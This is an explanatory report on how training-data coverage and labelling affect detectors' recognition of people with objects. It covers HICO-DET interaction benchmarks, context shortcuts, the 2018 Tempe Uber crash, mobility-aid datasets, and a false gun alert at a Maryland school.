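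If the detector returns only the larger box, a test that requires 50% overlap counts both a miss and a false alarm. A robot using this box could still steer round the person and the trolley, so the test score would overstate the error. But the box's centre would be 45 cm from the person's, and a path predictor that treated the whole box as one walking person could misjudge the person's next step.

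### Common parts, rare combinations

HICO-DET covers 80 kinds of object and 117 actions, which makes 9,360 possible pairs. *Detecting Human-Object Interactions with Action Co-occurrence Priors* (2020) points out that the dataset contains examples of only 600 of them, or 6.4%. Eighty of the 600 are "no interaction" classes, one for each object, so 520 describe actual interactions. Many of the missing pairs, such as riding an apple, make no sense, so most are probably not coverage gaps.

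The number of examples varies widely across the 600 classes. The training set has 117,871 labelled examples, an average of 196 per class, but Chao and colleagues count 138 classes with fewer than ten. Two classes, "jumping a car" and "repairing a mouse", had no usable training examples until the researchers added an image for each. Kilickaya and Smeulders report more than 1,000 examples of riding a skateboard but only one of riding a cow.

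Combinations can be rare even when their parts are common. Suppose a training set has 100,000 images of people, of which 1,000 show someone with a suitcase and 2,000 show someone carrying something on their head. If the two were independent, about 20 images (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.02) would show someone with a suitcase on their head. If a tenth of all images were taken at night, only about two of those 20 would be night scenes. In practice, the two are not independent. If most loads that people carry on their heads are baskets, the set might contain no suitcases on heads.

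Whether this matters depends on how well a model can combine things it learned separately. Kilickaya and Smeulders examined three early interaction detectors that all used the same object detector. This detector found 92% of the people and 90% of the objects in rare pairs, which was better than in common pairs. The interaction detectors were somewhat worse at judging whether the person and object in a rare pair were interacting, with 67–77% accuracy against 75–82% for common pairs. They were very poor at naming the interaction, with an average precision of 1–2% on rare pairs and 9–10% on common ones. Their main difficulty was therefore recognising the relation between the person and the object.

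Later systems have closed this gap on HICO-DET. The best version that Chao and colleagues tested had an average precision of 5.4% on the 138 rare classes and 8.5% on the rest. A recent detector called LINK reached 53.6% on rare classes and 47.6% on the others, according to *Harnessing Multimodal Large Language Models for Training-Free Human-Object Interaction Detection* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2026).

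Rarity may still matter despite these scores. Cai and colleagues also list five methods that use no task-specific training, and all five did better on the rare classes, by 3 to 14 percentage points. Rare classes may therefore be easier to recognise in the test images, perhaps because someone riding a cow is hard to confuse with anything else. If so, a trained detector that does as well on rare classes as on the others could still be losing accuracy to rarity.

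Tests that withhold some classes from training give more direct evidence. A version of a detector called DA-HOI scored 43.3% on rare action-object pairs that its developers had withheld and 45.2% on pairs it had trained on. When they withheld whole actions, it scored 36.9% on those actions and 45.7% on the others. Withholding an action therefore seems to lower the score much more than withholding a pair whose action the model has learned with other objects. However, DA-HOI builds on models with broad pretraining, and their web data may have included the withheld pairs.

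Overall scores on HICO-DET remain below 50%, partly because the labels are incomplete. Lei, Wang and Tan (2025), in *CrossHOI-Bench*, point out that a person halfway through an aircraft door may be boarding or leaving, but the dataset may accept only one answer. They also found that the training and test sets contain the interactions in almost the same proportions, differing by 0.088 on a measure where zero means identical. After they removed easy and repetitive scenes from the test set, the difference rose to 0.629, and both specialised detectors and general-purpose models did noticeably worse.

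### Which scenes cause errors

In *A Study of Failure Modes in Two-Stage Human-Object Interaction Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined the errors of two-stage detectors, which first find people and objects, then classify the interaction between each person and each object. The researchers ran four of these detectors (ADA-CM, CMMP, HOLa and LAIN) on the HICO-DET test images without further training. They left out images with no visible interaction, and three annotators sorted the rest by how many people each image showed, whether those people shared an object, and whether they were doing the same thing. The researchers kept only images that fitted a single type.

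| Scene | Images | Errors that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one object | 5,897 | None besides wrong actions |
| One person, several objects | 227 | Object boxes; confident wrong actions |
| Several people sharing an object, same action | 513 | Person boxes |
| Several people sharing an object, different actions | 303 | Person boxes; confident wrong actions |
| Several people, each with the same kind of object, same action | 621 | Wrong pairing; lowest scores |
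| Several people, each with the same kind of object, different actions | 146 | Wrong pairing; confident wrong actions |
| Several people with different kinds of object, same action | 1 | Too few images |
| Several people with different kinds of object, different actions | 9 | Too few images |

Of the 9,658 test images, 6,124 (63%) show one person, so these images dominate the usual overall score. All four detectors did worse on scenes with several people. When the researchers scored each type of scene separately, most multi-person types scored about the same as the single-person ones. They suggest that each type contains fewer different interactions and is therefore easier, so the scores for different types aren't strictly comparable. But all four detectors did clearly worse when several people were doing the same thing with separate objects of the same kind.

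The researchers then sorted the false detections into six kinds of error: a wrong person box, a wrong object box, a wrong action, a wrong object label, a wrong pairing of person and object, and a duplicate. One detection could contain several errors. Wrong pairings were most common when people had separate objects of the same kind. In one image, the detectors found the people and their wine glasses correctly but linked a toast to the wrong glass. Two people carrying similar cartons down a warehouse aisle could cause the same error.

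HOLa and LAIN made fewer pairing errors than the other two detectors. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because HOLa and LAIN use the object detector's internal description of each person and object, which might make neighbours easier to tell apart. Most two-stage detectors instead crop a region of the image for each pair, and in a crowd the crop includes parts of other people. The comparison can't confirm this explanation because it covers only four detectors, which also differ in other ways.

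Misidentifying the action was the detectors' most frequent error in every type of scene. Raising the confidence threshold removed many of these errors, but a considerable number remained above 0.5 where people were doing different things or one person was using several objects, so a higher threshold may not be enough. The analysis covers only false detections, so it doesn't measure how often the detectors missed a person entirely.

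The researchers also compared performance on different actions with the same object. For horses, sports balls, skateboards and bicycles, the detectors did better on the actions most common with that object in the training set. "Kick sports ball" had few examples but high scores, possibly because it makes up a large share of the examples with sports balls. Once a detector has found an object, it may be more likely to report the usual action with that object. A detector with this bias could label someone carrying a bicycle as riding it, which would cause a path predictor to estimate their speed wrongly. The evidence is a correlation, because the researchers didn't change the training set to see whether the errors changed with it.

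### Context as a shortcut

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, tested how far a model relies on what usually appears beside an object. The dataset COCO-Stuff has 2,209 images of skis with a person but only 29 of skis without one. The researchers trained a standard classifier, which lists the objects in an image without locating them, and measured its dependence on context like this:

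dependence = average score for the object with its usual companion ÷ average score without it

For skateboards and people, the ratio was 7.4. They then chose the 20 objects that depended most on a companion, and tested the classifier separately on images with and without it. Average precision was 66.2% with the companion and 24.5% without. The table gives results for five objects whose usual companion is a person. The last column shows the effect of a training method that reserved half of the model's final features for learning from images of the object alone and gave those images more weight.

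| Object | With a person (%) | Without a person (%) | Without a person, new training method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | 97.6 | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| Skis | 91.5 | 2.8 | 27.0 |
| Skateboard | 91.3 | 14.8 | 34.4 |
| Remote control | 70.5 | 23.7 | 21.2 |
| Handbag | 42.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Context explains only part of the drop without a person. Photographers take pictures of skateboards from more varied angles when nobody is riding them, and average precision tends to be lower when the target is rarer in the test images. But the new method used the same training images, so its gains for skis and skateboards suggest that the standard classifier was relying too much on people. Heat maps of the image areas that influenced the standard classifier's answers also highlighted the person when it reported a skateboard.

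In a more controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues kept the number of training images for each object constant and varied the share that showed it without its companion. The classifier recognised the object alone better as that share rose, so the mix of contexts mattered, not just the number of images. Deleting every training image that showed the two together raised the score on images of the object without its companion from 24.5% to 28.4%, but cut the score on images of both from 66.2% to 28.7%. Context often helps recognition, and the deleted images also contained most of the examples of the object.

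A replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), found the same kind of gap for attributes of animals, but had less success with the new training method. In the original study, the method raised the score on long-legged animals that weren't domestic from 18.5% to 29.1%, but in the replication the score fell from 12.0% to 9.4%. The evidence that models depend on context is therefore stronger than the evidence that this method corrects the problem.

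The same dependence could lead a model to report an object that isn't there. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that reports a refrigerator because the image shows a kitchen with a microwave. A model might likewise infer a phone from a hand raised to the ear, or a weapon from a gripping hand. This may be one reason school security systems have reported a snack bag and a clarinet as guns.

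General-purpose vision-language models also make errors that depend on what else is in the scene. Lei and colleagues tested several of them on 1,274 difficult HICO-DET images, each with four possible interactions, more than one of which could be correct. In one version of the test, a box marked the person in question, but 20–25% of the wrong answers from the models whose errors they analysed still described what someone nearby was doing. In one image, a model attributed a throw to a player who was blocking the ball.

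The models also tended to name the most obvious action and leave out others. For a person jumping with a surfboard, one model answered "jumping" but not "holding". With the person marked, 82% of the interactions InternVL3-38B chose were correct, but it found only 58% of the correct ones. Specialised detectors had less trouble with simultaneous actions, probably because their training images often carry several labels for the same person and object. A vision-language model may therefore describe a person's movement correctly but not mention what they are carrying.

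Newer evidence suggests that a model's first guess can influence how it interprets the rest of the image, though the measured effect is small. Cai and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026. Their system prompts the model to choose the best box for each person and object without considering the suspected action, and then to judge the action. It scored 33.2% on HICO-DET. The score fell to 32.8% when the model considered the suspected action while choosing boxes, and to 32.5% when its questions about the action built on its earlier proposals. But most people in HICO-DET use objects in ordinary ways, so a first guess based on context is usually right. The effect could be larger in unusual cases, such as someone carrying a bicycle on their shoulder.

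## People with bicycles, wheelchairs and other equipment who are not recognised as people

The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is one of the best-documented cases of an automated system failing to recognise a person with an object. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road lit by streetlights. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the system's internal data. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the findings on the software, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers those on the whole accident.

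### Six seconds in Tempe

The car carried a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), eight radars and cameras. The system combined their readings to label each object as a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, or as "other" if it could not identify the object. It then tracked each object and predicted its path. The woman was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk, while the car approached in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

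| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
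| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away and tracked her until the impact, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer round her to the right. It registered an emergency only at 1.2 seconds, when she was too far across for that manoeuvre to work.

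### How the labels led to the collision

A car can avoid an object it has labelled wrongly, as long as it predicts where the object is going. Uber's system based its predictions on the object's earlier positions and on a "goal" that depended on the label. For example, it generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. By 2.6 seconds before impact, it had tracked the woman moving across the road for three seconds, but it then changed her label to "bicycle" and stopped using that history. A tenth of a second later, it predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane.

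Objects labelled "other" had no goal. The system treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

Labelling the person a pedestrian would have helped only if the system had kept that label. Uber's design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the system gave pedestrians a goal only when they were near one. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from the person's measured speed, but only while the label stayed the same.

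If the system had correctly predicted her path 2.5 seconds before impact, the car could just have stopped in time. It was then about 46 metres from the point of impact. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, so a car travelling at 45 mph would need about 42 metres to stop.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have required harder braking than the system's limits allowed. In such cases, the system suppressed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another route, and it did not alert the operator during that time. Uber told the NTSB it had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. When the second ended, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Its design did not allow it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

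Uber was therefore relying on the operator to intervene, and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked afterwards. In a visibility test four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a stand-in with a bicycle from 194 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

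Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. In a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard XC90 either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. Production technology of the time could evidently detect a person pushing a bicycle.

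### Was missing training data the cause?

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs among the contributing factors. It did not trace the changing labels to the training set. Uber's classifier was very probably a learned model, since the accident report refers to machine learning in the development of automated driving generally, but the report does not describe how Uber trained it.

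One sentence in the report attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk. But elsewhere the report treats labelling someone and choosing a goal for them as separate steps, and explains that the system could predict a mid-block crossing for someone it consistently labelled a pedestrian. The lack of a crosswalk therefore better explains why the system gave her no goal than why it didn't label her a pedestrian.

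A gap in the training data is still a plausible explanation for the labels. A bicycle pushed alongside the body changes the person's outline, and the training set may have contained few people pushing bicycles, especially seen from the side at long range. The system also switched between labels, which suggests that none of them fitted well.

But Uber probably had recordings of people crossing mid-block. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times with their cameras recording, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. It is unknown how many of those people were pushing bicycles, or how many of the recordings Uber labelled and used for training.

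Poor sensor data is a less likely cause. The woman is visible in the camera recordings for only about the last two seconds, but the labels came mainly from the lidar, which supplies its own light. Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have labelled her a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, started braking with more than four seconds left, and prevented the crash. If so, the data contained enough information for a correct label.

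Uber had changed many parts of the software by then, and the NTSB does not say whether Uber had added training examples. The improvement could have come from more examples of people with bicycles, a better model or a better way of combining sensor data. To establish a coverage gap, an investigator would need to count the people with bicycles in the original training set, then retrain the original model with more examples of them and see whether the model's labels improved.

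Most of the changes the NTSB describes concern what happens after the system labels an object. The new version of Uber's software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and can predict that a pedestrian will cross mid-block. It no longer suppresses braking in an emergency, and it brakes hard even if it can only make a collision less severe. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and returned to two operators per car. Keeping the earlier positions should help protect anyone whose label keeps changing, including people with equipment that isn't in the training set.

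### Wheelchairs and strollers in driving datasets

Several driving datasets are public, unlike the one Uber used, so anyone can check how they label people with equipment. nuScenes has only 503 wheelchair boxes, and its official detection task leaves out wheelchairs and strollers. Developers can partly compensate for rarity through importance sampling, which shows a model rare examples more often, but the technique can't help with a category that has no label in the task. According to *nuScenes*, the most common category has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the least common, and the top entrants in its 2019 detection challenge all used importance sampling.

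The companion set nuImages also has labels for wheelchairs and personal mobility devices, according to *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023). But researchers who use a dataset often simplify its labels. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) trained detectors on nuImages with 11 categories, including one for pedestrians but none for wheelchairs or strollers. It merged debris and objects that people push or pull into a single category, "road object".

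Other datasets have no such labels. *MicroVision* (2026) is a dataset for detecting vulnerable road users, with 34,866 labelled objects in 8,706 images. Its five categories are pedestrians, cyclists, e-scooter riders, bicycles and e-scooters. Annotators have to label a wheelchair user as a pedestrian or leave the person out. Someone pushing a bicycle could be labelled as a pedestrian next to a bicycle or as a cyclist who has dismounted, and a model will learn whichever label the annotators chose.

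Human annotators also label small objects less consistently. *MicroVision* measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.96 for large objects but 0.78 for small ones, which made up 67% of the total. The labels are therefore least reliable for people who appear small in the image, often because they are far away. A fast car needs to recognise people at a distance.

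A dataset's definition of "person" can exclude wheelchair users without mentioning them. *InfraParis* (2023) defines a "person" as someone walking, standing or sitting on a surface such as the ground, a bench or a chair, and a "rider" as someone using a device to travel. Read literally, these definitions make a moving wheelchair user a rider. The dataset labels the pixels of both classes but provides detection boxes only for "person", so a detector trained on those boxes might learn to treat wheelchair users as background.

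Some datasets group equipment with unrelated things. *Human-centric Scene Understanding for 3D Large-scale Scenarios* (2023) merges uncommon categories that are similar in shape. Strollers become "cart", suitcases become "box", and phones, cups, handbags and many other items become "object in hand". *Peng Cheng Object Detection Benchmark for Smart City* (Wang et al., 2022) labels wheelchairs and strollers, but lists them with lorries and motorcycles under "traffic related", separately from "human related" categories. This grouping would do little harm if annotators also labelled the wheelchair user as a "person", but the list of categories doesn't show whether they did.

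Detectors trained on these datasets may still detect wheelchair users, because a visible head and shoulders could be enough for a detector to report a pedestrian. The effect on testing is more certain, because developers can't calculate a separate miss rate for wheelchair users if the test images use the same labels. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions* (Ni, Kühnel and Jiang, 2025) cites a finding that wheelchair users' death rate in car-related accidents is already 36% higher than that of standing pedestrians.

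### Datasets of people with mobility aids

Researchers have built a few specialised datasets to fill this gap. Kollmitz and colleagues made an early one for robots in hospitals and other public buildings. According to Ni and colleagues, it has more than 17,000 images with depth measurements and five categories: pedestrians, people in wheelchairs, people pushing someone in a wheelchair, people with crutches and people with walking frames. All the images were taken indoors, so a detector trained on them might not work well in a street.

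Researchers at Polytechnique Montréal filmed *PMMA* in an outdoor university car park, using a camera on a four-metre pole. They recorded three sessions on one day, which produced more than 28,000 labelled images. Graduate students who did not use mobility aids in everyday life acted out the scenes with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes.

The researchers trained seven detectors on these images: Faster R-CNN, CenterNet, YOLOX, DETR, Deformable DETR, DINO and RT-DETR. All had already been trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs. The table gives the lowest and highest average precision among the detectors for each category. These scores are averaged over several overlap requirements, some much stricter than 50%, so they are lower than scores that require only 50% overlap.

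| Category | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without a mobility aid | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| Person with a cane | 4.7 | 14.0 |
| Person walking with a walker | 8.4 | 52.2 |
| Person resting with a walker | 37.6 | 53.9 |
| Person alone in a wheelchair | 34.9 | 72.2 |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 12.7 | 44.2 |
| Person pushing someone in a wheelchair, as one group | 42.2 | 74.4 |
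| The person pushing, in such a group | 26.3 | 59.9 |
| The person seated, in such a group | 35.9 | 70.8 |

Every detector did better on people alone in wheelchairs than on pedestrians without aids. Wheelchair users are therefore not inherently hard to detect, at least for a detector trained on thousands of images of similar scenes. The detectors often confused cane users with ordinary pedestrians, probably because canes are thin. They also confused wheelchair users with walker users, and the researchers suggest that someone pushing an empty wheelchair looks too much like someone pushing an occupied one.

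How much these confusions matter depends on the system's purpose. A car that mistakes a cane user for a pedestrian without a cane still recognises a person, but a traffic light that gives slower walkers extra time needs to distinguish between the two. Ni and colleagues designed such a light and found that allowing enough time for 95% of people with walking impairments takes 5.8 seconds longer than for the general population.

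The researchers also tested three trackers, ByteTrack, BoT-SORT and OC-SORT, with the five best detectors. Results depended mainly on the detector and differed little among the trackers. In one test video, even the combination with the highest overall score produced 451 tracks where the annotators had marked 35. Breaks like these would be dangerous in a system that predicts paths from earlier positions, because each new track starts with no earlier positions.

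The good wheelchair scores are weak evidence of performance elsewhere, because the training and test images show the same car park on the same day, and probably the same few devices. The scores also don't show how often an ordinary pedestrian detector misses a wheelchair user, because every detector had trained on *PMMA*. To measure that, researchers would have to test detectors on *PMMA* without training them on it first.

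Ni and colleagues collected more varied images from eight thermal cameras at a road junction, in all four seasons and at different times of day. Thermal cameras record heat, so they work in the dark and make faces hard to identify. The 11,196 images cover 12 categories, including people with wheelchairs, strollers, luggage, shopping trolleys and bicycles. The annotators drew one box around each person and their equipment, so a person pushing a bicycle, as in Tempe, has a separate label.

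The researchers' detector reached an average precision of 89.1% on this dataset. This figure isn't comparable with the much lower *PMMA* results, because the categories, cameras and test images all differ. People without mobility restrictions greatly outnumber the others in the images. To compensate, the researchers changed the loss so that difficult examples counted for more, but this raised the score by only 0.4 percentage points. The standard version of the detector reached 88.1% without any of their changes, so most of the performance probably came from labelled images of the right scenes.

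Labelling every wheelchair simply as "wheelchair" can also hide a system's failure to tell manual chairs from powered ones. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test set that distinguishes the two. It is meant to help a driverless vehicle prepare for boarding, since powered chairs are often heavier and larger. The researchers trained four models on 4,362 other images and tested them on 194 photographs, 147 of manual chairs and 47 of powered ones.

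All four models recognised powered chairs less well than manual ones. The best, ConvNeXt-Tiny, identified 94.8% of the manual chairs and 83.7% of the powered ones. SigLIP 2, a model with broad web training, identified 80.3% and 61.0%, although the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of it. The test included just 47 powered chairs, so the figures for them are imprecise. The results also don't show whether powered chairs were too rare in the training images or are harder to identify. The models were classifying photographs already known to show wheelchairs, so the errors don't mean that the models missed the people in the photographs.

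The best model's accuracy rose from 92.1% on all the test images to 98.0% when it could skip the 30% for which its confidence was lowest. In those cases, a vehicle could take another picture or ask the passenger, but a car approaching someone at speed could not.

Ahmed and colleagues had to leave out 75 images from *PMMA* because the new annotators had judged the wheelchairs in them to be powered, while *PMMA* describes its wheelchair users as self-propelled. During screening, the researchers also rejected 116 candidate images because they showed children. This protects privacy, but it means the test cannot measure how well a model recognises the chairs that children use.

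### Robots reported to have missed a person

On 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, seized a man and crushed him to death. He worked for a robotics company and was checking the machine, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. In the first reports, the Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) said that the robot had apparently failed to tell him from a box, and Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* said that the police believed its sensor had identified him as a box.

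The police soon gave a different account. In *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), an Associated Press story published by Quartz, the head of investigations said that the machine only picked up boxes and put them on pallets, and was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence. Another officer said that its sensors were designed to detect boxes, and that security video showed the man approaching with a box, which probably triggered the arm. That officer called it "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

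On this account the sensor may have worked as designed, since there was a box in front of it. Nothing in the reports suggests that the machine could recognise people or that it had learned from a training set, so a gap in training data is very unlikely to explain the death. A barrier, or a switch that stops the arm when anyone comes within reach, might have protected him whatever he was carrying. At that stage the police thought human error was the more likely cause, but they were still checking the machine for defects.

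Recognition errors are a reasonable concern for delivery robots, which share pavements with wheelchair users and people pushing strollers, but robots can also obstruct people for other reasons. *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (McClure, 2026) attributes the trouble to robots too often failing to follow the rules of the road or pavement. In late summer 2026, a group of Coco robots blocked a pavement in Chicago. The company said an error as the robots left their station had caused several of them to change route at once, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). That explanation concerns planning, and the report doesn't mention anyone whom the robots failed to recognise.

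A robot that stops in front of a wheelchair user may have labelled the person correctly but waited in a bad place. It may also have detected an unknown obstacle, or nothing at all. A bystander might not be able to tell these cases apart, and only the first would rule out a recognition error. Identifying which one occurred would require a record of the robot's labels and planned movements, like the one the NTSB obtained from Uber.

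## Harmless objects in the hand reported as weapons

A gun detector can make the opposite error to the one in Tempe, recognising a person correctly but reporting a weapon that isn't there. On 20 October 2025, gun-detection software flagged a teenager with a bag of Doritos outside a Maryland high school, and armed police handcuffed him and three friends. Missing training images may contribute to such errors, but unclear pictures, cautious settings and the rarity of guns also cause false alarms, and the harm depends on how people respond to them.

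### How a camera-based gun detector works

The Maryland school used Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that analyses video from a building's existing security cameras. According to Omnilert's *AI Gun Detection Technology*, the software finds a human body, searches for a firearm close to it, and compares successive frames to judge whether someone is brandishing a gun. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that alerts above a set threshold go to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who can forward them to the school. Customers can also review alerts themselves, but according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023), Baltimore County's schools chose to outsource this work to Omnilert.

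Searching only near people rules out gun-like shapes elsewhere in the picture, such as a pipe on a wall. But it also concentrates the search on hands, which hold phones, drinks and keys far more often than guns. In another description of the product, Omnilert says the software detects a person first and then looks for a firearm in relation to that person. If it works strictly in that order, it could miss a gun held by someone it fails to recognise behind a large box, because it would never search that person's hands.

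Comparing frames removes brief errors but not lasting ones. Suppose the software mistakes harmless objects for guns in 1% of frames, and raises an alert only after detecting a gun in five frames in a row. If the errors were independent, a false alert would occur in one of every 10 billion five-frame sequences. But someone who holds a drinks can at hip height for several seconds looks almost the same in every frame, so an error in one frame will probably recur in the next.

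Distance limits what any detector can distinguish. If an image 1,920 pixels wide covers 20 metres at the distance where a person is standing, a 20 cm handgun is about 19 pixels long and a 15 cm phone about 14. Poor light and video compression blur them further. The two look the same when they are far enough from the camera. The error is then what Chen and colleagues call noise, which more training images cannot remove.

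### Why a gun detector needs pictures of phones

When the person is closer to the camera, the training set matters more. Suppose a developer trains a detector on 10,000 images of people holding guns and 10,000 of people with empty hands. The rule "report anything that sticks out of a fist" separates the two groups perfectly. A detector that learns this rule makes no errors in training, so it doesn't have to learn the difference between a barrel and an umbrella handle. It also scores perfectly on test images from the same collection, but in a school corridor it would report any phone that sticks out of a fist as a gun.

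With the addition of 2,000 hard negatives (images of people holding phones, drills and umbrellas), the simple rule now gets 2,000 of 22,000 images wrong, or about 9%, and training favours features that tell the objects apart. But these images mainly help with objects and situations that resemble them. Images of a phone at someone's ear may do little to help the detector recognise a shiny packet at someone's hip. Thirty kinds of object, ten grips, three heights and five kinds of lighting already make 4,500 combinations, and no developer is likely to film them all.

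A detector can also learn to rely on posture instead of the object if everyone with a bent elbow and a closed hand in the training videos is holding a gun. To prevent this, a developer could film the same people in the same poses with harmless objects.

### What vendors disclose

About a year before the Maryland alert, Omnilert knew that such examples were needed. In a set of slides, Omnilert (2024) compares synthetic, hybrid and "100% organic" training data and explains why it chose organic data, which contains no computer-generated images. One reason is that it gives as much attention to "training-out" objects, which the detector should ignore, as to "training-in" objects, which it should report. Omnilert also advises developers to include adversarial data (examples chosen because they are likely to fool the detector) and to measure how often a detector correctly ignores harmless objects,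 as well as how often it finds guns.

Omnilert's *Military Inspired AI Technology* says that the company selects its training images by hand and prefers quality to quantity, unlike developers who gather millions of gun pictures. A hand-picked collection can include more of the difficult cases that its makers have thought of, but it may lack look-alikes that didn't occur to them. A very large collection may include some of those by accident.

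Vendors disagree about training on computer-generated images. Omnilert's *Organic AI Training Wins Everyday Over Synthetic and Hybrid Approaches* argues that they are too perfect because they lack the flaws of real camera video. But some years earlier, the company had trained Gun Detect on simulations from video-game software, scenes from action films, and thousands of hours of video of employees holding real or toy guns. Another vendor, Arcarithm, photographed guns in front of a green screen and inserted them into scenes such as offices, producing 30,000 to 50,000 images of each of ten popular American weapons. CVEDIA's *Gun Detector* advertises a detector built with synthetic data as "resilient to other handheld objects".

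These descriptions give more detail about methods than about coverage. Arcarithm provides figures for guns, but a buyer worried about false alarms would want the same figures for phones, tools, musical instruments and food packets, along with the range of grips and lighting. To support its claim of resilience, CVEDIA would need to test its system on named objects and publish a false-alarm rate. Without such details, a buyer can't predict which harmless objects a detector will report as weapons.

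### The alert at Kenwood High School

The teenagers in the Maryland case were four football players waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County for a ride home after practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline of the evening.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
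| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Simpson (2026), in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, summarises the students' account of what followed. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards 16-year-old Taki Allen and his three friends. They ordered the students onto their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the students for not running away. According to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026), police body cameras recorded officers approaching with guns drawn and handcuffing the students.

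Before the police arrived, Omnilert's reviewers had forwarded the alert, the safety officials had recognised the mistake and cancelled the alert, and the principal had treated it as current 11 minutes after the cancellation. Under the school system's procedure, only the safety officials decide whether to call the police, and principals receive alerts and cancellations just for information.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated how the cancelled alert led to a police response. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, quotes the office's report at length. Fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed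 the message only after trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

School officials told the investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the investigators couldn't verify this because they received no attendance records. The investigators recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, that the school system review how many people receive alerts, and that training take place twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and police in November 2025.

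More hard negatives might have prevented the alert, but they would not have fixed the way people handled it. Any detector will raise some false alarms, so a school needs a reliable way to stop the response to one. On its web page *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes automatically logging cancellations in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. Either measure might have stopped the response at Kenwood.

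### What the software reacted to

In a passage quoted by The Banner, the inspector general's report attributes the alert to the student's hand movement, "including its position and angle", rather than to the bag of Doritos blamed in headlines. It states that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". Investigators described an unidentified item extending slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle, near his hip or pocket. According to Matthews, the report also mentioned the object's reflective properties, and an Omnilert spokesperson told The Banner that the lighting on the bag had contributed.

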